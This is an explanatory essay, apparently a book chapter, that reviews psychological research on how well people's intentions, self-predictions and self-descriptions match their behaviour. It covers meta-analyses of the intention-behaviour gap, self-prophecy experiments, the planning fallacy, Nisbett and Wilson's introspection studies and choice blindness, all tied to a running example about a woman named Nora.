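Psychologists have measured how often people do what they intend. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review combined ten meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that the review covered 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people said they intended and what they later did. Differences in intention therefore account for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the differences in behaviour. Most of the gap comes from people who mean to do something and don't, whom Sheeran calls "inclined abstainers", rather than from people who do things they hadn't meant to do.

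A correlation between intention and behaviour can't show that the intention caused the behaviour. A woman who has run every morning for years intends to run tomorrow and probably will, but her habit could explain both. To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too.

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group. They measured the effects by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. The treatments raised intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about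 75 per cent of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64 per cent on behaviour. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) pooled experiments on physical exercise and found a weaker effect on behaviour.

Webb and Sheeran give some support to the view that resolving to do something makes a difference, but behaviour changed only about half as much as intention. The reasons Sheeran and Webb give for the gap closely resemble the things Nora can't settle by deciding. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intention after five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had something else to attend to. In another study, people who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they firmly intended to go. People who form an intention while calm also tend not to consider how they will feel when the time comes.

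According to Sheeran and Webb, the best sign that people will act on an intention is that they report the same intention when researchers ask again later. A feeling of moral obligation also helps, which is a point in favour of Nora's promising. Experience with an act makes intentions more reliable at first, but intentions matter less once the act has become a habit, so Nora's fifteen years of silence are a bad sign. Nora may also be less likely to speak up if her friends admire her for planning to, because people who get credit for such an intention sometimes feel that they have already become the person they wanted to be.

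The wording of the question matters too. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which people's behaviour matched what they *expected* to do more closely than what they *intended* to do. It suggests that people asked about their intentions think mostly about whether an act is desirable, while people asked for a prediction also consider whether they can manage it. The trainee should therefore ask Nora both "do you mean to?" and "do you think you actually will?"

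### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Asking people to predict what they will do can also change what they do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman had callers telephone people picked from a directory and ask them to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Three days later a different caller made the request, which other people received without the earlier call. Sherman also ran two experiments on students about things they might be embarrassed to do. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the results for every group.

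| Request | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect for charity for three hours | 48% | 31% | 4% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 29% | 33% | 67% |

For the charity request, 48 per cent of people predicted they would agree, but only 4 per cent of those asked without first making a prediction did. When the people who had made predictions were asked three days later, the share who agreed was 17 percentage points lower than predicted. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". With the song and the essay, making a prediction reduced the number who agreed, which again brought behaviour close to what people had said.

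The groups were small, with about 46 people in each for the charity request. The result also concerns agreeing to collect, which is easier than turning up to do it.

The sociologist Yamaguchi (2007), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (roughly, "Reactivity and self-generated predictive validity"), worked out what this means for tests of self-predictions. If 48 per cent of people say they will do something and only 4 per cent do it, the correlation between prediction and behaviour can't be higher than about 0.22, even if everyone who did it had said they would. If a researcher finds a much higher correlation, asking people for predictions may have caused part of it.

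Later results were mixed. Before the 1984 American presidential election, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, asked 32 students whether they would vote. All of them said yes, and about 87 per cent voted, compared with about 62 per cent of students who weren't asked to predict. A similar experiment on registering to vote found no clear effect. A much larger study of 1,139 people before a Senate election in 1986 also found no clear effect. Turnout was 86 per cent among those who had predicted and 87 per cent among the rest. Spangenberg and Greenwald point out that turnout was so high that it had little room to rise. They combined 11 studies, including the failures, and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.13.

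Wood and colleagues later pooled 116 tests of whether asking people about their intentions, or asking them to predict their behaviour, changes what they do. The average effect was *d* = 0.24, with larger effects for acts that were easy and socially desirable. They included only published work, and journals tend to publish positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. An effect of 0.24 would raise Nora's chance of speaking from 30 per cent to about 39 per cent. But objecting to a manager is not easy, so the effect on her would probably be smaller.

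Nobody has shown why the effect occurs. Wood and colleagues examined four explanations, including the discomfort of acting against one's principles, and found little support for any of them. Some of Sherman's subjects may simply have been making up their minds when they answered. A person who gets a strange request on the telephone has a few seconds to respond, and may refuse to give up an afternoon or agree to sing the national anthem without thinking it over. Someone who was asked earlier to predict her response has already had a chance to decide.

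To measure how well people predict their own behaviour, researchers should compare one group's predictions with the behaviour of a similar group that made none, as Sherman did. If they only check whether people did what they said they would, some of the agreement may come from asking the question rather than from self-knowledge.

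## How well do people's accounts of themselves match what they do?

People's intentions correlate with their behavior at about 0.53, but an intention is only one kind of self-report. People also describe their traits, their abilities, and how they would behave in situations they have never faced. Psychologists have checked all of these against observation. The self-report gap is the difference between what an agent says about its dispositions and what observation shows. Its size depends a good deal on what the observers measure.

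For a long time, few researchers checked people's accounts of themselves against their behaviour. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that in 2003, 70 per cent of the personality studies in the *Journal of Research in Personality* relied on self-reports alone. That same year, an anonymous reviewer argued that people's own ratings were the best standard for judging their personalities, and that if they weren't, personality assessment as a whole needed rethinking.

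### Four days of recordings

Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl began by asking 61 people in Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, reading and watching television. They asked how accurately people can judge how often they do each one, and how accurately they can judge how often someone they know well does it. For every behaviour except laughing, the participants thought people judge themselves more accurately, usually by a wide margin.

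The psychologists then recruited 80 students, who rated how often they did each thing compared with the average person. Each student named three people who knew them well, mostly friends, parents and partners, and those who replied rated the student in the same way. From Friday to Tuesday the students wore a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, without their knowing when. Research assistants listened to about 300 recordings per student and noted what the student was doing in each.

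The recordings captured 20 of the behaviours well enough to use. On average, the students' self-ratings correlated with their behaviour at 0.26, as did the combined ratings of their friends and relatives. A single friend's ratings correlated at 0.23, so pooling opinions was not the only reason the outsiders were as accurate as the students.

A correlation of 0.26 is only slightly better than guessing. If ratings and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a student who puts herself in the top half for some behaviour will be right about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

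The averages hide large differences between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Correlation with students' own ratings | Correlation with friends' and relatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Being with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
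| Talking to one other person | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Only three of the 20 gaps between the students and the outsiders were statistically significant (arguing, attending class and talking to one other person), and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for individual rows, such as that students who skip classes prefer not to dwell on it, are therefore speculative. The result for arguing is especially shaky, because arguments turned up in about 0.2 per cent of the recordings, which is less than one recording per student.

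The overall tie between the students and their friends and relatives is better supported than the result in any single row, and it came despite the students' advantages. The students had observed themselves every day, while many of the friends and relatives lived in other towns. They also controlled the behaviour they were describing, so someone who had just called herself sociable could have gone out more that weekend. The friends and relatives did as well as the students even though they had less information than they would have had in a strict test of privileged access.

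The comparison with "the average person" probably lowered everyone's score. Two students who watch the same amount of television may give different ratings because they picture different average people. The friends' ratings would have the same problem, so it doesn't explain the tie.

The students and their friends also knew partly different things. When Vazire and Mehl used both sets of ratings together, the average correlation with the students' behavior rose to 0.33, and each set added about the same amount of information beyond the other.

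In some of the earlier studies that Vazire and Mehl review, outsiders did better still. Strangers who had only briefly met people predicted how outgoing they would be in a laboratory at 0.65, against 0.39 for the people themselves. In a study of heart-failure patients, spouses' ratings of how well the patient could cope helped to predict who would survive the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. The studies that favoured self-ratings mostly checked them against further self-reports. This test is lenient, because someone who wrongly thinks he is cheerful may also report a cheerful week.

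### Visible traits and flattering ones

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that two features of a trait affect who judges it better. The first is how easily other people can see it. Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, is largely hidden from others, so people should judge their own neuroticism better than their friends do. The second is how much the trait matters to a person's opinion of himself. Most people very much want to be clever and attractive, and this wish interferes with their judgement, so their friends should judge these traits better.

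If the wish inflated everyone's opinion equally, it wouldn't lower the correlation, just as Nora's steady error of about four occasions didn't lower hers. Rank order changes only if people are wrong by different amounts or in different directions, and Vazire thinks they are. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she says that motives can distort people's views of themselves in many directions. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she adds that close friends tend to be positive but realistic. Her example is Mike, who says he isn't especially smart while his friends call him brilliant, a disagreement that an intelligence test can settle.

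This model is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Vazire and Mehl found no clear effect of visibility among their 20 behaviours, though 20 are too few to rule one out. *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) tested the model on 87 people who wore recorders for two days and found modest effects. Research on abilities fits the model only in part. According to *Believing in one's abilities*, a 2022 review, friends and peers often judge a person's verbal intelligence better than the person does, while people are better judges of their own skill in understanding themselves and dealing with others. Both judge creativity with some accuracy. Creativity is about as flattering a trait as verbal intelligence, so how flattering a trait is can't fully explain who judges it well.

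Standing up to a bully is both visible and flattering, so if Vazire is right, Nora's friend should be better than Nora at judging whether she would do it. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study of a similar trait, in which Kolar and colleagues found that acquaintances' ratings of how assertive people were matched their assertiveness in the laboratory more closely than their own ratings did. But Nora's friend can see whether she stands up to a bully only when she faces one. If he has never seen her with her manager, he has to guess from how she treats other people.

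### Do people know what they are good at?

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or the judgement of a teacher or supervisor. The average correlation was 0.29, hardly higher than the figure for the students' daily behaviour, even though schools and employers regularly give people feedback on their abilities.

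Across the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan reviewed, the correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and their performance ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as detecting lies from someone's manner, to 0.63 for competence in a language. They put much of this difference down to feedback. A language learner finds out at once when a waiter doesn't understand her, but people rarely find out whether a man who seemed shifty was lying.

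People's self-ratings also matched their performance more closely when the question was narrow (0.28) than when it was broad (0.18), and on simple tasks (0.32) than on complex ones (0.20). Each comparison rests on a handful of meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't test the differences formally, so the smaller ones may mean nothing. Ratings made after the task were hardly more accurate than those made before it (0.29 versus 0.27), which is surprising, since doing a task might be expected to teach people something about how good they are at it.

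Nora's question about herself is hard by these standards. Confronting a manager is complex and unfamiliar, and when she says nothing, nobody tells her she has failed.

### When the test is at fault

A low correlation between self-reports and observed behavior doesn't always mean that people are wrong about themselves, because the observation may be inaccurate instead. Psychologists noticed this when questionnaires about impulsiveness and self-control hardly correlated with laboratory tasks meant to measure the same things. In the stop-signal task, for example, volunteers press a key as fast as they can whenever a symbol appears, but have to hold back if a signal follows it.

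Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) argue in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* that the correlation is weak because many of the behavioral tasks are unreliable and because people go through different processes when they answer a questionnaire than when they do a task.

Suppose four volunteers know themselves perfectly, so each can say exactly how many slips they would average in this task over a great many sessions. But they do the task only once, and a bad night's sleep or a noise in the corridor pushes their scores up or down.

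| Volunteer | Slips the volunteer expects (the true average) | Slips on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 11 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 |
| Carl | 11 | 7 |
| Dora | 13 | 17 |

If we calculate the correlation as we did for Nora, we get 20 divided by the square root of 20 × 84, or about 0.49. The 20 and 84 under the square root are the sums of the squared distances in the two columns. The correlation is less than half of what a perfect match would give, even though nobody in the table is mistaken about himself or herself.

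A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Here it is 20/84, or about 0.24, and the rest of the variation is luck. Perfect self-reports should correlate with the scores at the square root of the reliability, which is the 0.49 we found. Moderately good self-reports, which would correlate at 0.5 with a perfect measurement, should correlate with scores on this task at about half of 0.49, or 0.24.

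If the volunteers did the task on ten separate days, and luck on one day had nothing to do with luck on the next, averaging their scores would cut the variance due to luck to a tenth and raise the correlation to about 0.87.

Many real tasks are unreliable partly because of how they were designed. As *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) explains, psychologists built tasks such as the stop-signal task to produce the same effect in nearly everybody. That is ideal for studying how minds work in general, but it leaves few differences between people to measure. In the paper's own data, performance on the stop-signal task was largely unrelated to what people said about themselves. The paper also cites a large recent study by Huang and colleagues, who found that impulsivity tasks gave less consistent results from one session to the next than questionnaires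 did.

But people can also be consistently wrong about themselves. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) reports on a questionnaire about how well people keep track of their own thinking. People answered its eight questions consistently. Yet those who rated themselves higher tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a set of pattern puzzles. Noise in a task pulls a correlation towards zero, and doesn't normally turn a positive one into a negative one, so an unreliable task is a poor excuse here. (Some of the study's other measures showed no relation to the questionnaire in either direction.)

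Noise also explains part of the gap in the larger studies. The recordings covered only about two and a half hours of each student's life, a small sample of anyone's habits. For abilities, Zell and Krizan could compare ten meta-analyses before and after correcting for measurement error, and the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35, which left most of the gap in place.

The other reason, that questionnaires and tasks involve different processes, is harder to correct for. On a questionnaire, people usually report how they behave in general, while a task often measures the best they can do for ten minutes. A boy who says he is restless may be right even if he sits perfectly still when a researcher asks him to, because he may fidget through every meal at home.

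### What questionnaires can predict

Behavioral tasks are often no better than questionnaires at predicting what happens outside the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt that they are better measures. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (2022) found that, in French schools with many low-income pupils, questionnaires were consistently better than tasks at predicting how pupils behaved and got on at school. Questionnaires filled in by teachers correlated most highly with these outcomes, although researchers had expected them to be the worst method. The study supports the use of questionnaires, but once again an outsider's answers did at least as well as the person's own.

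Other psychologists defend self-reports. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argue that asking people directly is a better method than indirect tests, such as timing how fast people pair words.

The largest body of evidence in favour of self-reports comes from research on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Studies had linked these traits to dozens of life outcomes. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 of these links, typically with about 1,500 people each, because many findings in psychology had failed to replicate. He found 87 per cent of them again. They were typically 77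 per cent as strong as in the original studies, so a correlation of 0.30 would have shrunk to about 0.23.

People's descriptions of themselves therefore contain real information about how their lives go. It is less clear how much, because the people in Soto's surveys reported both their traits and their outcomes, and did so at the same time. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* lists this among the limitations Soto pointed out. He also noticed that his effects tended to be larger when the original study had also relied on self-reported outcomes. People who like to think well of themselves may exaggerate both their diligence and their success at work, and the two reports will then correlate even if neither is accurate.

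Defenders of self-reports often add that a single act is a poor test of a general trait, and they are right, for the same reason that one session was a poor test of Anna and Ben. But this defence doesn't help everyone who relies on a self-report. The four volunteers' estimates would correlate at 0.87 with their average over ten days, but at only 0.49 with what they did on one of those days. An employer who will have Nora in the office for years can reasonably care about the average. The trainee needs to know about Thursday, and luck matters more on a single day than in an average.

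### Late theses and good intentions

These correlations don't show whether people think too well of themselves. To test that, researchers need predictions in the same units as the results, such as days or pounds. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses and asked when they would hand them in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

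The students who finished had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers had also asked them when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only about half finished by that date.

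Yet the predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to be slower than the others generally were. A tutor could have used the predictions to judge whose thesis would arrive first, but should have added three weeks to each one when booking time to mark the theses. As Armor (2006) puts it, people can be optimistic "without being entirely unrealistic".

In a second study, 104 students predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework and a job at home, such as fixing a bicycle. On average, the coursework took 10.7 days rather than the predicted 5.8, and the jobs took 9.2 rather than 5.0. Buehler and colleagues warned some students that their predictions would be checked, and these students were just as optimistic as the others, so they probably weren't just trying to sound good. The students were on average 74 per cent sure that they would finish their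 coursework on time, but 37 per cent of them did.

In the third study, of 78 students with school projects, actual finishing times correlated at 0.81 with the students' predictions but at 0.91 with the projects' deadlines. Someone who knew only the deadlines could therefore have predicted the order in which the students finished better than the students did. The 0.77 for the theses is better evidence of self-knowledge, because the theses had no outside deadline of this kind, although a supervisor who had seen the drafts might have predicted the finishing times equally well.

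Buehler and colleagues had these students think aloud while making their predictions. About 71 per cent of the thoughts concerned plans for the project, and about 1 per cent concerned things that had gone wrong before. So in the fourth study, they tried reminding people of their past. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, to do at any time in the following week or two.

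| What students did before predicting | Average underestimate | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.3 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled when they had finished similar work | 1.0 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and described how it could happen again | 0.1 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past did little on its own to correct students' predictions. They remembered that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish earlier this time. The bias toward early predictions disappeared only when they also had to describe how they could end up finishing at their usual time again. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate. They still missed by nearly two days, but were now too late about as often as too early.

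People in a fifth study who predicted how long someone else would take were also biased, but in the other direction. They expected him to take longer than he did.

Lateness is only mildly shameful, and people may be worse at predicting their own behaviour when their virtue is at stake. According to *On the psychology of self-prediction* (2014), people overestimate how likely they are to give blood, save money and look after their health. Epley and Dunning's (2000) study of generosity, *Feeling "holier than thou"*, starts from the finding that people typically think they are more likely than their peers to do kind and selfless things. They can't all be right, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether they misjudge themselves or their peers. Suppose members of a group each put their own chance of giving to a charity at 80 per cent and other people's at 50. If 80 per cent of them then give,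 they underestimated everyone else. If 50 per cent give, they were right about everyone else and overestimated themselves.

The Psychologist reports that people predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. Nora can use this without her friend's help. To predict whether she would speak up, she could ask herself what the woman at the next desk would do.

People sometimes underrate themselves too. Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. Both beliefs can arise without vanity. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 in an easy quiz knows she did well, but may not realise that everybody else did too. After a hard quiz, she knows she did badly and assumes that others did better. Telling people their own scores increased both errors, and telling them other people's scores reduced both. So when nine in ten people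 call themselves good drivers, it may be partly because driving is fairly easy.

### An insult in the room

People often most want to know about situations they have hardly ever been in. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the best-known experiment on such a situation, by Kerry Kawakami, a psychologist at York University in Canada, and her colleagues.

A volunteer sat in a room with two other people, one black and one white, both actors. The 120 volunteers came from various ethnic groups, but none was black. The black actor left to use a phone and bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then either said nothing, said "Typical, I hate it when black people do that", or used a racist slur. When the black actor came back, all three filled in a form about their mood, and the volunteer chose one of the other two as a partner for a word task.

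Half the volunteers went through this. The others only heard it described and predicted how they would feel and whom they would choose. They expected to be very upset by either remark, and only 10 to 20 per cent expected to choose the white partner. Of the volunteers who were in the room, 63 per cent chose the white partner. They were no more upset after a racist remark than after none, and if anything they chose the white partner more often after the slur than when nothing was said.

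Seeing the scene more vividly didn't help people predict their choice. Kawakami showed another group a film of it, shot from the volunteer's point of view, and 17 per cent said they would choose the person who had made the remark, whereas 73 per cent of the people who actually faced the choice did so. That is discouraging for Nora, who hopes to learn what she would do by picturing the meeting in more detail.

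Yong considers whether people predicted only what society expects them to say, and replies that those in the room faced the same expectations. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who reads about the remark and then has to choose a partner can see that the choice tests her principles. Someone in the room was also choosing a partner for a word task, and could pick the white partner without telling herself that race had anything to do with it. Some of the gap between prediction and behavior may come from how the choice looked to each group, rather than from people misjudging how they would feel.

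Two other psychologists, Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie, offered a kinder explanation, which the Yale Daily News reported. They pointed out that people's emotions depend on the role they see themselves in. Those who read about or watched the incident were thinking of themselves as believers in equality, while someone in the room may be thinking of herself as a volunteer with a form to fill in. If so, each group reported its feelings correctly for its role, and the forecasters mistakenly assumed that they would still be in the same role during the incident itself.

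John Dovidio, one of Kawakami's co-authors, thinks instead that people who say they aren't prejudiced often have biases they are unaware of, and that when somebody else's behaviour fits those biases, it strikes them as less wrong than they had expected. People would stay with the white actor under either his explanation or Smith and Mackie's, so their choice of partner can't show which is right.

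The experiment was also small, with about 60 people divided among three versions of the incident, but it isn't the only evidence. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed research on predicted and actual reactions to racism and sexism, and found that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

Nora's situation is probably harder than the figures suggest. The volunteers only had to choose a different partner for a word game, whereas Nora has to contradict a man who decides whether she keeps her job. But she has had fifteen years of meetings like Thursday's, while few of Kawakami's volunteers can have been in a situation like the experiment's before. If she draws on that experience, she should do better than they did.

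People may also learn less about themselves than they should from going through a frightening situation. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* (2025) describes an experiment that put people at a great height in virtual reality. Their self-reported thrill-seeking had no detectable relation to how much they sought thrills in the simulation, and their reported fear had no detectable relation to their physical reactions. A single session is a noisy test, and a fast heartbeat can mean excitement. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people walking down a dimly lit path reported no more fear of crime than people on a well-lit one, although their heart rates had risen by 17 per cent.

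In Kawakami's experiment, one group predicted their reactions and another went through the incident, so the experiment measured only the average error. It didn't show whether the people who expected to be angriest would have been angrier than the rest, as the students who expected to take longest over their theses did take longer. To find out, researchers would have to collect predictions and then put the same people through the incident. Making a prediction might also change how people behaved, as it did in Sherman's telephone study.

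## Where do people's accounts of themselves come from?

In 1977 two psychologists argued that most explanations people give for their own behavior are guesses, and that someone who had never met them would guess the same. If so, when Nora says she kept quiet because she was tired, she is probably guessing, even though it doesn't feel that way to her.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, accept that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they feel and what they plan to do, but deny that people can observe one mental event causing another. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, thought of the usual answer, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. Only this last step uses information an outsider wouldn't have.

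Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain themselves with theories about what causes what, most of which they share with the people around them. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and leaves, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, but anyone told about the incident could give the same explanation. Riccardi finds a similar idea in Nietzsche, though Nisbett and Wilson supported theirs with experiments.

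### Stockings and detergent

Interviewers in a shop invited 52 passers-by to take part in what looked like a consumer survey. Each person compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

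Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with smells. They weren't sure why position mattered. Shoppers may usually look at everything before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants in such studies could hardly have known what had influenced their choices. A shopper sees the stockings once, in one order. To know that position affected her choice, she would have to know what she would have chosen if the order had been different. Even the interviewers learned of the effect only by adding up everyone's choices.

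In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they could think of in various categories. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had named Tide, students said that their mothers used it or that they liked the box, and almost never mentioned the word pairs.

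If the cues didn't discourage anyone from giving the expected answer, half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the whole explanation. The cue made the difference for the other half, though their mothers' use of Tide may have contributed. Neither the students nor the psychologists could tell who was in which half. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

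This excuses people for not knowing, but it doesn't show that they knew. The shoppers could have said that they had no idea whether position mattered, and almost all of them flatly denied it. (Some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson also admitted.)

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers in another way. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper feels each pair in turn, finds the last pair smoothest and picks it. If she says "it felt smoothest", she has correctly reported how she decided, but she doesn't know that it felt smoothest because it came last.

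That seems a good defence of introspection, but it is less help to someone who wants to know her own dispositions. The shopper tends to favour whatever she sees last, and her report, though correct, leaves that tendency out. The same is true of Katsafanas's angry customer when he says he was rude because the cashier seemed to snub him.

### People who weren't there

Nisbett and Wilson's strongest evidence came from asking people who hadn't taken part. In a study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether readers learned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether they expected to meet her. By comparing readers who had a detail with readers who didn't,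 the researchers could measure how much it actually affected opinions of her.

The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

| What readers judged | Correlation between readers' reports and onlookers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects |
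|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their opinion of her intelligence, but so did the onlookers, whose guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. The readers could not identify what had affected their other three judgements, and the onlookers made much the same mistakes.

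Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is also more accurate than the guess of an onlooker given just a general description of the situation. This is close to the strict sense of privileged access, but their onlookers had far less information than the readers, so it is more damaging that people's reports were only as accurate as the onlookers' guesses.

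In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner objected to treating people's agreement with onlookers as evidence that they can't introspect. They have a point about correct answers. If a man and his wife both say that he takes two sugars in his tea, it doesn't follow that he worked it out the same way she did. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two people reached their answers in the same way, as when two pupils give the same wrong answer on a test. So the argument from agreement depends on the lower three rows of the table.

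Those rows are weak evidence. Each correlation compares five pairs of averages, one for each detail. If we treat the five details as a sample of all those the file might have contained, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with anything from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee charms half the readers and equally annoys the other half, and each reader reports this correctly. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An onlooker who says the coffee makes no difference would match the average but be wrong about every reader.

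Smith and Miller objected to the statistics too. They reanalysed this study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. They suggested that psychologists find out when people have such access instead of arguing over whether they have it.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Few psychologists took up the suggestion. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how this line of research stalled. In 1987 the psychologist Peter White called Nisbett and Wilson's original claim untestable, partly because nobody had clearly defined what a mental process is. Johansson and Hall, at Lund University in Sweden, wanted explanations that they could be sure were wrong, so they used a conjuring trick.

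In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. But in three of the fifteen pairs, he used a hidden second card to give them the photograph they had not chosen.

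People noticed 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) straight away, and no more than 26 per cent even counting what they said in interviews afterwards. Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the real ones. Some explanations could only be about the wrong face, as when someone who had picked a blonde said he chose her for her dark hair. Others must have been about the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face said he chose her because she smiled.

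Johansson and colleagues also asked those who had missed every switch whether they would notice if somebody did this to them, and 84 per cent predicted that they would, although they had just failed to. The researchers named this failure to notice the switches choice blindness. In the 2006 study, another 80 people noticed 27.5 per cent of the switches, and a computer analysis found very few differences in wording between explanations of real and switched choices.

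People can make up reasons for choices they didn't make, but that isn't enough to conclude that they also make up their reasons for real choices. But if nobody can tell the invented explanations from the genuine ones, a fluent, confident explanation is weaker evidence of why someone did something.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether people would do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, but for one of each student's three switched choices, the interviewer kept the photograph face down until after a long interview. She took the student back to the moment of choosing and asked *how* they chose, never *why*, with questions such as "What did you look at first?" and "And then?" Students recalled imagining how a woman would react if they said hello, or holding one face in mind and laying it over the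 other like a tracing.

Students noticed the switch in 80 per cent of choices (20 of 25) when they were interviewed and 33 per cent (16 of 48) when they were not. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance.

The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a student could notice a switch by remembering which face she had chosen, without knowing why she chose it. An interview gave her 17 to 45 minutes to recall that face before she saw the wrong one, whereas without an interview she saw the wrong one at once. The interviewer also knew which photographs were switched. Still, asking people to describe what happened, in order and in detail, seems a better way to find out than asking them to explain themselves.

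A more serious challenge is that many people may have noticed the switches without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which switched eight of the choices. People mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing every pair. This brought the share they identified to 92 per cent, with few false alarms.

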